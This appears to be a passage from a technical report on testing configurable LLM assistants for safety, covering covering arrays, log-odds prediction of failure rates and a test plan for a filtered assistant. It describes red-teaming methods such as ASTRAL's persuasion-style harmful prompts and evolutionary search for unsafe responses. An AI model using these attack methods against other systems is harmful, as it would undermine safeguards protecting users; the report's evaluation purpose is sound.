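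The learned order's advantage was largest when few tests were run. The first ten tests in the learned order found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions, while the first ten in strongest-first order found about 30%. By 200 tests, the difference between the methods had nearly disappeared.

Each Qwen model's order drew partly on results from the other, which may have helped. LLaVA-1.5 had no closely related model among the four and still reached 79%. For BLIP-2, the five-point gain over strongest-first could be due to chance.

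Collecting the other models' results took between 327,000 and 420,000 queries, so the method makes most sense for a developer who already has full results from earlier models. It can also miss failures. After 25 tests in the learned order, Qwen2.5-VL still failed another joint condition on 7.5% of the questions it had passed so far, and Qwen3-VL did on 6.5%.

### Checking that the failures were real

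Wan and Wang turned off the models' randomness, but answers can still vary between runs. They therefore reran all 2,209 joint failures from the two Qwen models, along with an equal number of joint conditions under which the same questions had passed.

About 90% of the failures recurred, while only 0.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's passes and 0.6% of Qwen3-VL's became failures. Of the 325 affected questions, 312 still failed at least one joint condition. Chance therefore can't explain most of the failures.

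Even a flip rate of 0.3% matters, because passes far outnumbered failures. The affected Qwen2.5-VL questions had about 61,000 passing joint responses. If 0.27% of those flipped, that would add about 160 failures, compared with the 113 that disappeared in the rerun. This estimate is rough because it rests on three flips out of 1,111, but it suggests that a second full run would find a similar number of failures, some of them in different places.

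Grading errors were a bigger concern for questions that failed just one joint condition, because a single wrong grade could put them on the list. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 of these failures and confirmed 57.

### Reordering multiple-choice answers

A language model may change its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options appear in a different order. Four options have 24 possible orders, so testing them all requires 23 extra versions of every question. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used six instead in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025).

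They took the six from a *sequence covering array*, a list of orderings in which any t items appear in every possible order. For t = 3 and the options A, B, C and D, their list was

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB.

Removing D from each ordering in the list leaves ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB, which are all six orders of the other three options. Removing any other option instead also leaves all six orders of the remaining three. No shorter list could do this, because each ordering of four options contains only one order of A, B and C.

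The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on questions from eight subjects. They counted a question as a failure if any of the six reorderings changed the chosen answer, even from one wrong answer to another. The failure rate ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. The model had answered 88% of the marketing questions correctly in their original order, so a good score didn't guarantee stable answers.

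The researchers also ran all 23 reorderings for four of the subjects, but OpenAI's daily request limit prevented them from doing the same for the rest. With about a quarter of the tests, the six orderings found 78% of the unstable questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra.

These are good results, but six random reorderings might have done just as well. If a question's answer changes under six of the 23 reorderings, a random six will include at least one of them 88% of the time. If it changes under only three, the figure is 62%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues didn't compare against random reorderings, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of covering every order of three options from the benefit of running six more tests.

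The paper also reports that the model sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same ordering. Some of the changes counted may therefore have had nothing to do with order. The paper suggests that future arrays may need to cover each combination more than once.

### Coverage of safety prompts

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applied coverage to harmful requests. The tool combines 14 subjects, such as drugs or terrorism, with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. For example, a request about financial crime might be written as role-play and cite a made-up expert. One language model writes a prompt for each combination, and another grades the tested model's response. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how external testers later used the tool on that model before its release.

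ASTRAL can select combinations by pairwise coverage, which would need at least 14 × 6 = 84 combinations. But in the main experiment, Ugarte and colleagues ran all 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations with three prompts each. These prompts exposed nearly twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of prompts from an existing dataset. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from coverage, because the model that wrote the prompts was also given examples of prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5.

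ASTRAL did less well in a later comparison. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) gave ASTRAL, random search and a method based on four-way combinations two hours each on six models. ASTRAL found more failures than both other methods on only two models, and the three performed about equally well on the rest.

Sorokin and colleagues' own method found the most failures on each of the six models. It uses *evolutionary search*, which starts with random combinations of features, keeps those that led to the worst responses, and mixes and alters them to make new ones. On average, its tests exposed failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative.

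This kind of search can keep returning to the same weakness. The researchers grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method reached. On four of the six models, random search and the four-way method both reached more groups than evolutionary search. The four-way method did not reach more groups than random search on any model, so there was no sign that covering combinations made the failures more varied.

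Evolutionary search is a good way to find failures but a poor basis for a claim about every configuration, because by design it runs few tests on combinations that look safe. If it finds no failures, that result doesn't show how many combinations are bad.

### Coverage of neurons

Earlier research applied covering arrays to the inside of a neural network. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treated each neuron, one of the network's small units, as a setting that is either on or off. Their tool, DeepCT, generated inputs until most pairs of neurons in a layer had appeared in all four on/off combinations.

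DeepCT was tested on two small networks that read handwritten digits. It was far more successful than random testing at finding small changes to an image that made the network misread it. But the comparison was biased against random testing, because it excluded the 266 images (out of 1,000) on which random testing had already succeeded.

Later work gives little reason to revive this approach for language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of neuron coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. A test set could therefore score well on coverage just because its inputs were unusual. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on such methods and listed the link between coverage and the aims of testing as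 an open problem.

### How far the results carry over to safety settings

Pairwise arrays did poorly in *M3-Test*, but they might not do as badly on safety settings, because Wan and Wang were looking for something different. They counted an affected question as found only if that question failed one of its 25 tests. The evaluator of the example assistant wants to find configurations with failure rates above 1%, and can run hundreds of requests on each.

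An array may do better at that task. For Qwen2.5-VL, blur combined with neighbouring-key typos caused failures about 4% of the time, averaged over all strengths. Every pairwise array includes this combination at one pair of strengths. If those strengths were typical, 500 questions would produce about 20 failures, which would be easy to notice.

Results for safety policies could also differ in either direction. The largest of the four models in *M3-Test* has 8 billion parameters, and all four gave short factual answers. A model's mistakes on blurred photos may be a poor guide to whether it refuses dangerous requests. A safety setting also stays the same from one request to the next, while Wan and Wang's random edits affected each question differently.

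*Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the evaluator's problem. It describes a tool that summarises computer code, with about 200,000 combinations of prompt, input and generation settings. If a person spent five minutes judging each of 30 summaries per combination, the work would take 57 years without a break. The paper's pairwise plan has 12 combinations, which would take 30 hours.

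Ackerman and colleagues justify the plan with the *sparsity-of-effects principle*, the expectation that single settings and small combinations explain most of the variation in results. For safety settings, an evaluator would need to show that this expectation holds. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that combinatorial testing also doesn't predict what the untested combinations will do.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) offers some support for the principle in AI agents. Liu tested all 32 on/off combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to review each step). On questions that required looking up several facts, a statistical model that added one fixed effect per component explained 91.6% of the variation in an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent's scores. Adding terms for pairs of components made predictions for left-out combinations worse.

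However, most of that success comes from one component, tools. Configurations with tools scored 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those without scored 0.04. The remaining 8.4% of the variation amounts to a typical error of at least about 0.02, which is partly noise but is twice the size of a 1% limit. Liu also found a possible three-way effect that pairs could not explain, though he describes it as exploratory.

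The same study suggests that an order learned from some models may not suit others. Adding reflection to an agent with tools lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 7 points but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by 7 points. These figures come from single runs, so the true difference could be smaller.

Liu measured performance, not safety. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a full set of safety configurations and worked out how many settings each failure needs, as NIST did from bug reports for ordinary software. Abdulkadir's grid of 48 configurations comes closest, but its results were too noisy to work this out. *SameFact* measured its interactions more precisely, but it varied only two factors within each model, so it couldn't detect a failure that needs three. An evaluator who uses a pairwise array on safety settings is therefore relying on a pattern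 that researchers have observed in other software but haven't yet tested on these settings.

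## Predicting configurations that were not run

An evaluator who has measured some configurations can try to predict the failure rates of the others. This is unnecessary for the example assistant if its filters act only on finished responses, because 18 generation conditions then determine every result. If the filters also check the text that tools return, there are 6,249 conditions, and predicting the results for most of them would avoid generating millions of responses.

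### A baseline and one term for each setting

Engineers already predict the speed of configurable software this way. In *Performance-Influence Models for Highly Configurable Systems* (2015), Siegmund, Grebhahn and colleagues write the running time of a configuration c as

Π(c) = β₀ + Σ φᵢ(c) + Σ Φᵢⱼ(c) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline, each φᵢ is the effect of one setting, and each Φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of two settings together. Interactions among three or more settings have their own terms. In a simplified version of their database example, the baseline is 50 seconds, encryption adds 20 and compression adds 15. With both on, the run takes 75 seconds instead of 85 because compressed data is quicker to encrypt, so the interaction term is −10.

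A model of a program with many settings has too many possible terms to fit at once. Siegmund and colleagues start with no terms and repeatedly add the one that reduces the model's error most, stopping when another term would barely help. They consider an interaction between settings only if those settings have already turned out to matter.

On six real programs, the best version of the method had average errors between 1.5% and 18.8%. *SNAPPerf* (Lbath, Amini and Okun, 2026) does better with a model trained once on about 29 million artificial systems. The model needs only a few measurements of a new program and no further training. On 12 real programs, its median error was 2.8% and its mean error was 9.8%, compared with 4.7% and 21.7% for the best earlier method. Its mean error was lower because it avoided the occasional very large errors that other methods made.

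Speed is easier to predict than safety. The method of Siegmund and colleagues requires a program to run at about the same speed each time, and they expect defects to be considerably harder to predict because they are more isolated events. *ConfigCrusher* (2019) also points out that a fitted formula describes one version of a program under one workload. A new version of the language model would therefore need new measurements.

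### Why failure rates need a different scale

Adding effects makes sense for durations but can give impossible results for percentages. Suppose two safeguards, each used alone, cut a failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, a fall of 1.5 percentage points. Adding the two falls predicts a failure rate of −1% with both on.

Statisticians avoid this by adding effects on the *log-odds* scale. If p is the failure rate, the odds of failure are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding a term on this scale multiplies the odds, and every total converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. Adding the effects of the two safeguards this way gives a predicted failure rate of 0.12%.

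The failure rates in the next table are invented. Tools are on in every row, and the evaluator has measured the first five configurations.

| Tier | Effort | Violence filter | Measured | Predicted by adding percentages | Predicted by adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | high | block most | 0.2% | | |
| Professionals | high | block most | 0.4% | | |
| Adults | low | block most | 0.6% | | |
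| Adults | high | off | 0.4% | | |
| Adults | low | off | 2.4% | | |
| Professionals | low | block most | not run | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Professionals | high | off | not run | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Professionals | low | off | not run | 2.6% | 4.7% |

Let P, L and V equal 1 for professionals, low effort and the violence filter being off, and 0 otherwise. The fitted formula is

log-odds of failure = −6.21 + 0.70P + 1.10L + 0.70V + 0.71LV.

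Without the last term, the formula would predict 1.2% for adults at low effort with the filter off. The measured rate was 2.4%, so the evaluator needs an interaction term for effort and the filter. For the last row, the terms add up to −3.00, which converts to 4.7%.

The choice of scale can change whether a configuration is predicted to meet the limit. For professionals at low effort with the filter at "block most", adding percentages predicts a rate within the 1% limit, while adding log-odds predicts one above it. Log-odds are the more sensible default, but real effects may not add up on that scale either, so the evaluator would have to run the configuration to learn whether it meets the limit.

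The formula also has five terms and only five measurements to fit, so it would match any five results perfectly. The measurements are estimates, too. With 1,000 independent requests per configuration, the 95% confidence interval for the 4.7% prediction runs from about 0.9% to 22%. With 10,000 requests each, it runs from 2.8% to 7.9%.

A configuration with no failures needs a small adjustment, because zero has no logarithm. One option is to add half a count to both the successes and the failures, as *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm* does for eye-tracking data. No failures in 1,000 requests then counts as a failure rate of about 0.05%.

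People who evaluate language models have begun to use the log-odds scale too. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives each prompt template a quality score and each question a difficulty score, and models the log-odds of a correct answer as quality minus difficulty. The method could estimate the spread of scores across 100 templates from the number of answers normally needed to evaluate two.

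*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates the same spread without scoring the questions. With 300 answers on one benchmark, the estimated distribution was off by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Such methods could support a claim about most configurations, but an error of that size is too large for a 1% limit. The estimated spread also doesn't show which configurations are bad.

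Hierarchical models also pull noisy estimates towards the average of similar cases. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for fitting them to AI evaluations. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that they gave steadier estimates than resampling whole groups of results. The drawback for a safety evaluator is that if a dangerous configuration has had few requests, a hierarchical model will pull its estimate towards those of its safe neighbours.

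### Choosing the next configuration to run

Early results can show where more testing is worthwhile. When Siegmund and colleagues tested a compiler with 53 on/off options, their first round of tests suggested that only 10 of them affected speed. Restricting the pairwise tests to those 10 options would cut the number of combinations from 2,809 to 100.

The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, choose requests instead of configurations, but the same reasoning applies to both. To estimate an average, their method picks the test that will most reduce the uncertainty about that average. To find failures, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each prediction and looks for cases where

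prediction + β × standard deviation ≥ threshold.

A larger β makes the search favor configurations whose failure rates are more uncertain. Suppose configuration A has a predicted failure rate of 0.7%, with an upper bound of 0.9%, and configuration B has a predicted rate of 0.4%, with an upper bound of 3%. B is the better choice to run next, because only B could plausibly exceed the 1% limit. An evaluator who looked only at the predicted rates would run A instead.

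ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a model's performance to within one percentage point. Its predictions start from the results of other models, as the learned order in *M3-Test* did. Those results may become less useful for prediction as models improve. Tironi and colleagues cite a study in which methods for estimating a benchmark score from a subset of questions rarely beat a random sample when applied to stronger models.

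A few runs without a failure don't justify dropping a case from the search. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that, among prompts that had produced no failures in five attempts, the content of the prompts still helped predict which would fail in further runs.

The calculated uncertainty assumes that the formula has the right terms. Leaving out the term for a three-way interaction sets that interaction to zero, so the search does not choose configurations to detect it. An evaluator should therefore use some of the runs to test configurations drawn at random.

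### TestifAI

*TestifAI* applies prediction to AI models that sort images or text into categories. Its settings are changes to the input, such as blur, contrast and scale, each with six levels from 0 (no change) to 5. Three kinds of change give 6³ = 216 combinations. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The method works as follows:

1. Run the 91 combinations with at most two changes, and record how often the model is right. To save time, stop each test once its results have settled.
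2. Check whether the changes act independently. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time with one change, 80% with another and 70% with a third. If they are independent, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time with the first two and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% with all three. A chi-squared test compares the predictions for pairs with the measured results.
3. To allow for changes that aren't independent, train a *random forest* on the measured results. This is a predictor that averages many decision trees, in this case 100.
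4. Use the forest to predict the 125 combinations with three changes.

The researchers tried this on five tasks: reading handwritten digits, classifying small photos, detecting objects in driving scenes, recognising traffic signs, and judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They also ran every combination to check the predictions.

The paper's headline result is an error of less than 7% for averages over groups of combinations. For single combinations, over 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true success rate, and on two tasks all of them were within 5 points. But those figures include the roughly 90 combinations the forest trained on. If its predictions for all of those were within 10 points, as many as 21 of the other 125, or about one in six, could be off by more than that.

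The hardest group was the 27 combinations with all three changes at level 3 or above, none of which the forest had trained on. On the worst of the five tasks, the forest's prediction for the group's average was off by 10.9 points. Its predictions for some individual combinations were probably further off, since errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

The researchers chose the forest's settings by checking which ones best predicted a set of measured results from configurations with three changes, so the experiment used a little more data than the results for single changes and pairs.

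Skipping the combinations with three changes saved 58% of the model runs. Stopping tests early raised the saving to 62–83% on the four image tasks but made no difference on the Quora task. Training on the simplest combinations first gave better predictions than training on the same number of random ones. This was true with three changes at once and with four, which gives 1,296 combinations.

This is good evidence that simple combinations contain a lot of information about complex ones. But an error of 5 or 10 points is many times larger than a 1% limit. The method could help an evaluator find where a model's success rate drops from 95% to 60%, but not distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%.

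### How an accurate predictor can miss a dangerous configuration

Siegmund and colleagues also tested their method on artificial programs whose true formulas they knew. For one of these, the predictions were off by 1% on average, although the fitted formula was missing three to five of the real terms. A missing interaction affects only the configurations that contain it, so it hardly changes the average error.

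Suppose the example assistant fails on 0.1% of requests under nearly every configuration, but on 30% when five values occur together: professionals, tools on, medium effort, and both the violence and dangerous instructions filters off. Those values occur together in 4³ = 64 of the 18,720 valid configurations. A predictor that gives 0.1% for every configuration has an average error of about 0.1 percentage points, but it is wrong by about 30 points for the customers who most need a warning.

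Configurations with only four of the five values all fail at the normal rate, so their measurements would look the same if the dangerous interaction didn't exist. Sending more requests to them or using a better algorithm wouldn't help. The stepwise search would never try the missing term either, because none of its settings has a visible effect alone.

*TestifAI* has the same problem. It assumes that if every pair of changes is independent, all three together probably are too. This may often be true, but the pair results don't guarantee it. A model could match the predictions of 72%, 63% and 56% for the three pairs and still be right only 10% of the time with all three changes. The researchers recommend also running some three-change combinations when evaluators suspect such effects.

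Predictions are also less reliable for configurations far from those the evaluator measured. Suppose the assistant's default is adults, medium effort, tools off, the output classifier on, and every filter at "block most". Only 204 valid configurations, including the default, differ from it in two settings or fewer. A configuration for professionals with low effort, tools on and every filter off differs from the default in eight settings.

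To predict that configuration from the 204, a formula with pairwise interactions has to add eight single effects and 28 interactions to the baseline. If each of the 36 terms has an independent error of about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, the total is typically off by 0.6, which makes the predicted odds wrong by a factor of 1.8. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is off by 3.6 and the odds are wrong by a factor of 37. The configuration with the fewest working filters, where a failure could do the most harm, therefore gets one of the least reliable predictions.

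### Testing the predictor

An evaluator can check a predictor by holding back some configurations, predicting their failure rates and then running them. Some of these should differ greatly from the training data, unlike in *Pimp My LLM*, where the training and held-back configurations came from the same samples. For the assistant, the evaluator could fit the formula to configurations within two changes of the default and test it on those four, six and eight changes away.

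Checking predictions only against averages over many configurations can hide large errors for a single one. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fitted a log-odds model to the success of AI agents with different language models, agent software and tool descriptions. The fitted model's predictions closely matched the success rate on each task, but that comparison averaged each task over all the configurations.

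Each prediction should come with a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain a new measurement a stated share of the time. The interval has to allow for chance in the new measurement as well as errors in the formula. A configuration with a true failure rate of 0.5% will produce nine or more failures in 1,000 requests about 7% of the time, so a measured rate of 0.9% doesn't prove that a prediction of 0.5% was wrong.

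The evaluator can then count how many held-back results fall inside their intervals. *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Prediction for Highly Configurable Software Systems via Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) states that intervals from standard Bayesian methods are often inaccurate. Lbath and colleagues report better results, with 90% intervals that contained 92% of the true values in the median case.

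Prediction intervals can have good coverage overall but poor coverage for the riskiest configurations. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of the safest nine-tenths of configurations but only 45% of the riskiest tenth, overall coverage is still exactly 90%. The evaluator should therefore check coverage in the riskiest group separately. Even intervals with exactly 99% coverage would miss the true value for about 187 of the assistant's 18,720 configurations.

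Finally, the evaluator should deliberately search for the worst configuration. A computer can calculate an upper limit for each of the 18,720 configurations in moments, and the evaluator can run the ones with the highest limits. Starting from the configuration with the worst result, the evaluator can change one or two settings at a time, including settings the formula treats as harmless, and continue from any configuration that turns out worse.

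If the search finds a configuration that clearly fails on 3% of requests, the claim that every configuration stays within 1% is false. If it finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how good the search is. Lbath and colleagues note that when engineers use a predictor to look for the fastest configuration, a more accurate predictor doesn't always lead them to a better one. The same may be true when evaluators look for the most dangerous configuration.

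An evaluator can test the search by having a colleague secretly plant a fault. For example, the colleague could make the assistant give a harmless but forbidden answer whenever three particular values occur together. If the search misses this fault, it could easily miss a real one that also depends on three values.

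## A test plan for the example assistant

How much testing the assistant needs depends mainly on what happens after a filter blocks something. If a block ends the exchange, about 10,800 responses can support a claim about all 18,720 configurations. If the assistant is an agent that tries something else after a block, even 45,000 responses leave most tool-enabled configurations untested.

In both cases, the evaluator first writes down the claim that, for one version of the model, every valid configuration fails on at most 1% of a stated mix of requests.

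### When a block ends the exchange

| Step | Input | Cost | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the rules | The feature model and the code that applies the settings | No model responses | The code enforces the constraints and thresholds in all 18,720 configurations |
| Run the model | 600 requests in each of the 18 generation conditions, with blocking disabled | 10,800 responses | How often the model itself fails in each condition |
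| Score the filters offline | The stored responses | 64,800 scores from the five filters and the classifier | The failure rate of every configuration |
| Check the live product | 20 requests in each of the 36 loosest and strictest configurations | 720 responses | The live filters follow the rules used in the offline calculation |

Running 600 requests under every configuration would produce 11.2 million responses. At one minute per response, grading them all would take one person about 94 working years, while grading 10,800 would take 180 hours of work.

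The rule check should cover both the settings page and the code behind it. A script can submit all 36,864 combinations and confirm that the product accepts exactly the 18,720 valid ones. The live check is meant to catch mundane mistakes, such as a server that still loads last month's thresholds.

In each generation condition, the evaluator counts a request as failed if the loosest filters let a harmful response through, or if the strictest filters leave a legitimate request unanswered. A request that avoids both failures can't fail under any filter settings in that condition. If all 600 requests pass, the evaluator can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more for every configuration in the condition. The sample is just large enough to do this for all 18 conditions with 95% confidence overall.

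Many conditions will have at least one failure, even if the true failure rate is only 0.1%. The evaluator can decide in advance that any such condition gets 2,000 new requests and passes if no more than six fail. This keeps the overall confidence at 95%. If every condition had a true rate of 0.1%, about eight would need the second batch, which would add about 16,000 responses.

A condition can fail this combined test even when each of its configurations is within the limit, so after a failure the evaluator has to use the stored scores to calculate each configuration's failure rate.

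### Following one fault through the plan

Suppose the assistant copies drug doses from web pages without checking the units, but only when the user is a verified professional, tools are on, and effort is medium. At high effort it checks a second source, and at low effort it doesn't look doses up. With those three values set, it gives a dangerously wrong dose in 4% of responses. The fault affects 1,024 valid configurations.

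The rule check finds nothing, because the operator allows this combination and the code works as intended. The 19-row pairwise array would miss the fault too.

Running the model reveals the problem because one of the 18 generation conditions is exactly this combination. The 600 requests in that condition would produce about 24 wrong doses, and a grader that recognised only half of them would still flag about 12. The neighbouring conditions (adults instead of professionals, tools off, or a different effort level) don't show the problem, so the evaluator can tell that the problem requires all three settings.

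The offline scores then show whether stricter filters would help. An answer with a wrong dose looks much like one with the right dose, so probably none of the filters would block it. In that case, the operator would have to fix the model's behaviour or forbid the combination.

All of this depends on testing with the right requests. If questions about doses were so rare that the fault appeared in only 0.1% of responses, a test of 600 requests would miss it 55% of the time.

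### When a block changes the agent's next step

Suppose the five filters also screen the text that tools return, so that their levels affect what the agent writes. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes a real case in which two models with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, scored differently on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents. Fable scored 5.1 points lower because its cybersecurity safeguards affected tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

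The 12,480 configurations without tools still need only nine generation conditions. The other 6,240 each need their own runs, so the evaluator has to choose among them:

| Part of the plan | Responses | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nine generation conditions with tools off | 5,400 | The failure rate of all 12,480 configurations without tools |
| The loosest and strictest filters for each tier and effort level, with tools on (18 configurations) | 10,800 | The failure rates of these 18 |
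| A pairwise array with tools on (18 more configurations) | 10,800 | No pair of values causes a high failure rate wherever it occurs |
| A random check, with a newly drawn configuration for each request | 6,000 | The average failure rate with tools on |
| A search guided by prediction (20 configurations) | 12,000 | The failure rates of these 20 |

The plan requires 45,000 responses in total, whereas running all 6,249 conditions would require 3.7 million. The evaluator should use saved copies of web pages so that differences between runs come from the settings, not from changes to the web.

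The 19-row array from earlier works here if the evaluator turns tools and the classifier on in every row. One row is already among the extreme configurations, which leaves 18 to run. In theory, a pairwise array could need as few as 16 configurations, or 9,600 responses. Covering every triple would take at least 64 configurations, or 38,400 responses.

The extreme configurations no longer set limits for the ones in between, but they are still worth running. The agent reads the most unscreened text when every filter is off, and it has to work around the most blocks when every filter is at its strictest. The plan should also include other configurations, because 574 extreme configurations in the JHipster study revealed only two of the six faults.

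The random check gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. If six of the 6,000 responses fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the average is below 0.2%. At most a fifth of the configurations with tools could then have failure rates above 1%, which is a much weaker claim than the evaluator set out to make.

For the guided search, the evaluator fits a formula to the results so far and runs the 20 configurations that could plausibly be worst. The search can disprove the claim about every configuration but can't prove it.

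The pairwise array might miss the fault with drug doses. Only one row combines professionals with medium effort, and its filter for dangerous instructions is set to "block some". That filter might block the page with the doses, so the row could pass. The run with every filter off would catch the fault. The random check probably would too, because about 985 of its 6,000 requests would go to affected configurations and about 39 would get wrong doses.

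If the fault also required particular levels of three filters, it would affect only 16 configurations. The random check would then send about 15 of its 6,000 requests to those configurations, and would have a 54% chance of producing no wrong doses.

### Offering fewer configurations

The operator can make the claim easier to support by offering fewer configurations. If customers chose one overall filter strength instead of five separate ones, adults and professionals would each have four filter options and minors would have two, leaving 90 valid configurations. Even for the agent, the evaluator could run all 30 configurations with tools, plus the nine conditions without them, for 23,400 responses. That is about half as many responses as the sampling plan requires, and it covers every configuration.

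Some customers would not get the settings they want. A company that makes war games, for example, might want a loose violence filter and a strict filter for sexual content. The operator could add a preset for that combination, and testing it with tools at all three effort levels would take another 1,800 responses.

Alternatively, the operator can keep all nine settings but have the product reject any combination that hasn't passed a test. Customers of the agent could then choose from the 12,480 configurations without tools and up to 56 with tools. If someone asked for another configuration, the evaluator could run 600 requests on it before the operator switched it on. An impatient operator might approve the configuration before it is tested.

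If the operator wants to keep more combinations, the evaluator can raise the strength of the array only where settings are likely to interact. Audience tier and effort influence how the agent reacts to a blocked page, while the filters determine whether the page is blocked. Covering every combination of tier, effort and the level of any one filter takes at least 30 configurations, or 18,000 responses. Combinations of three filters are a lower priority because, if the agent gets the same notice whichever filter blocks a page, a second filter that blocks the same page has no further effect.

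### Retesting after an update

A new model version invalidates the stored responses, so the evaluator has to run all 18 generation conditions again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows why one configuration isn't enough. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response:

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| API, without a system prompt | 96.94% | 94.67% |
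| claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.54% | 99.53% |

The share of harmful responses rose from about 3% to 5% for developers who used no system prompt but hardly changed on claude.ai, so anyone who retested only claude.ai would have missed the increase. Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers and graded the responses conservatively, so users may see lower rates.

An update can also improve a model's behavior in one area and worsen it in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but did worse on tracking and surveillance.

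These updates come often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several safety addenda for updates to its GPT-6 models, including one for an update on 29 October 2026, less than two months after the company published its first GPT-6 card. At that pace, a plan that needs 10,800 responses is practical, but one that needs millions isn't.

The evaluator should keep every request that exposed a failure and run it again on each new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of regression testing with old jailbreaks. The saved requests shouldn't count towards the failure rate, because the evaluator selected them for making an earlier model fail. The evaluator should estimate that rate from new requests drawn from the usual mix.

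A filter update takes less work to test if a block ends the exchange, because the evaluator can run the new filter on the stored responses. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* in August 2026 that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%. Testing that change by rescoring would require stored answers from two models, since Fable 5 now answers many requests that previously went to a weaker model. For an agent, the evaluator would have to repeat the runs with tools.

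A new setting can also enlarge the plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces an optional fast mode. If the example assistant offered something similar, it would be cautious to treat it as a generation setting until tests showed it made no difference. That would double the conditions to 36 and the responses to 21,600.

### Monitoring configurations in use

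After launch, the operator should log each response with the full configuration, the model that wrote it, and each filter's decision. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that during outside testing of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's coding tool sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who looked only at the answers could credit them to the wrong model. OpenAI made a similar mistake and revised its health scores for GPT-6 Astra after finding a misconfiguration in the original evaluation.

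The easiest thing to monitor is how often each configuration blocks a response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports only an average across all users, with safeguards triggering in under 5% of sessions. Separate figures for each configuration are more useful. If the tests predicted that 2% of responses would be blocked under one configuration and the live figure is 6%, either its users ask different questions from those in the tests or something is broken.

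Block rates don't count the harmful responses that every filter misses, so someone also has to grade a random sample of the responses users received. This is slow for rarely used configurations, so monitoring can't replace testing before launch. A configuration that handles ten requests a day takes a month to produce 300 responses, and if it fails 3% of the time, about nine failures will have reached users by then.

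Attackers also keep looking for weaknesses after a product launches. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card said the company would run automated attacks continuously during deployment, and that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Retests of the assistant should cover all 18 generation conditions, since a jailbreak fixed for adults may still work under another system prompt.

### How the plan compares with published guidance

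In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The kit recommends testing the finished application first and then its components, such as the system prompt and filters. Testers can test a component alone or compare the application with and without it. The kit warns that a correct output may hide a fault inside the application, which is also the reason to inspect responses before the filters act.

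Changing one component at a time from a baseline of adults, tools off and medium effort would not reveal the fault with drug doses. The fault appears only when the tester both turns tools on and switches from adults to professionals.

The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are sensible for finding common problems, but 50 responses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, and 200 rule out those above 1.5%. The plan's 600 requests provide only 12 for each of 50 topics, well below IMDA's minimum of 30. Testing 30 per topic would take 1,500 requests in each generation condition, or 27,000 responses in total.

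The kit underestimates how many prompts it takes to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. It gives a figure of roughly 10,000, but with 10,000 independent prompts, the chance of seeing even one failure at that rate is only 63%. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts.

IMDA also says monitoring after deployment is essential. Singapore has separate guidance for agents, which was updated with case studies in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

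### What developers report about the configurations they tested

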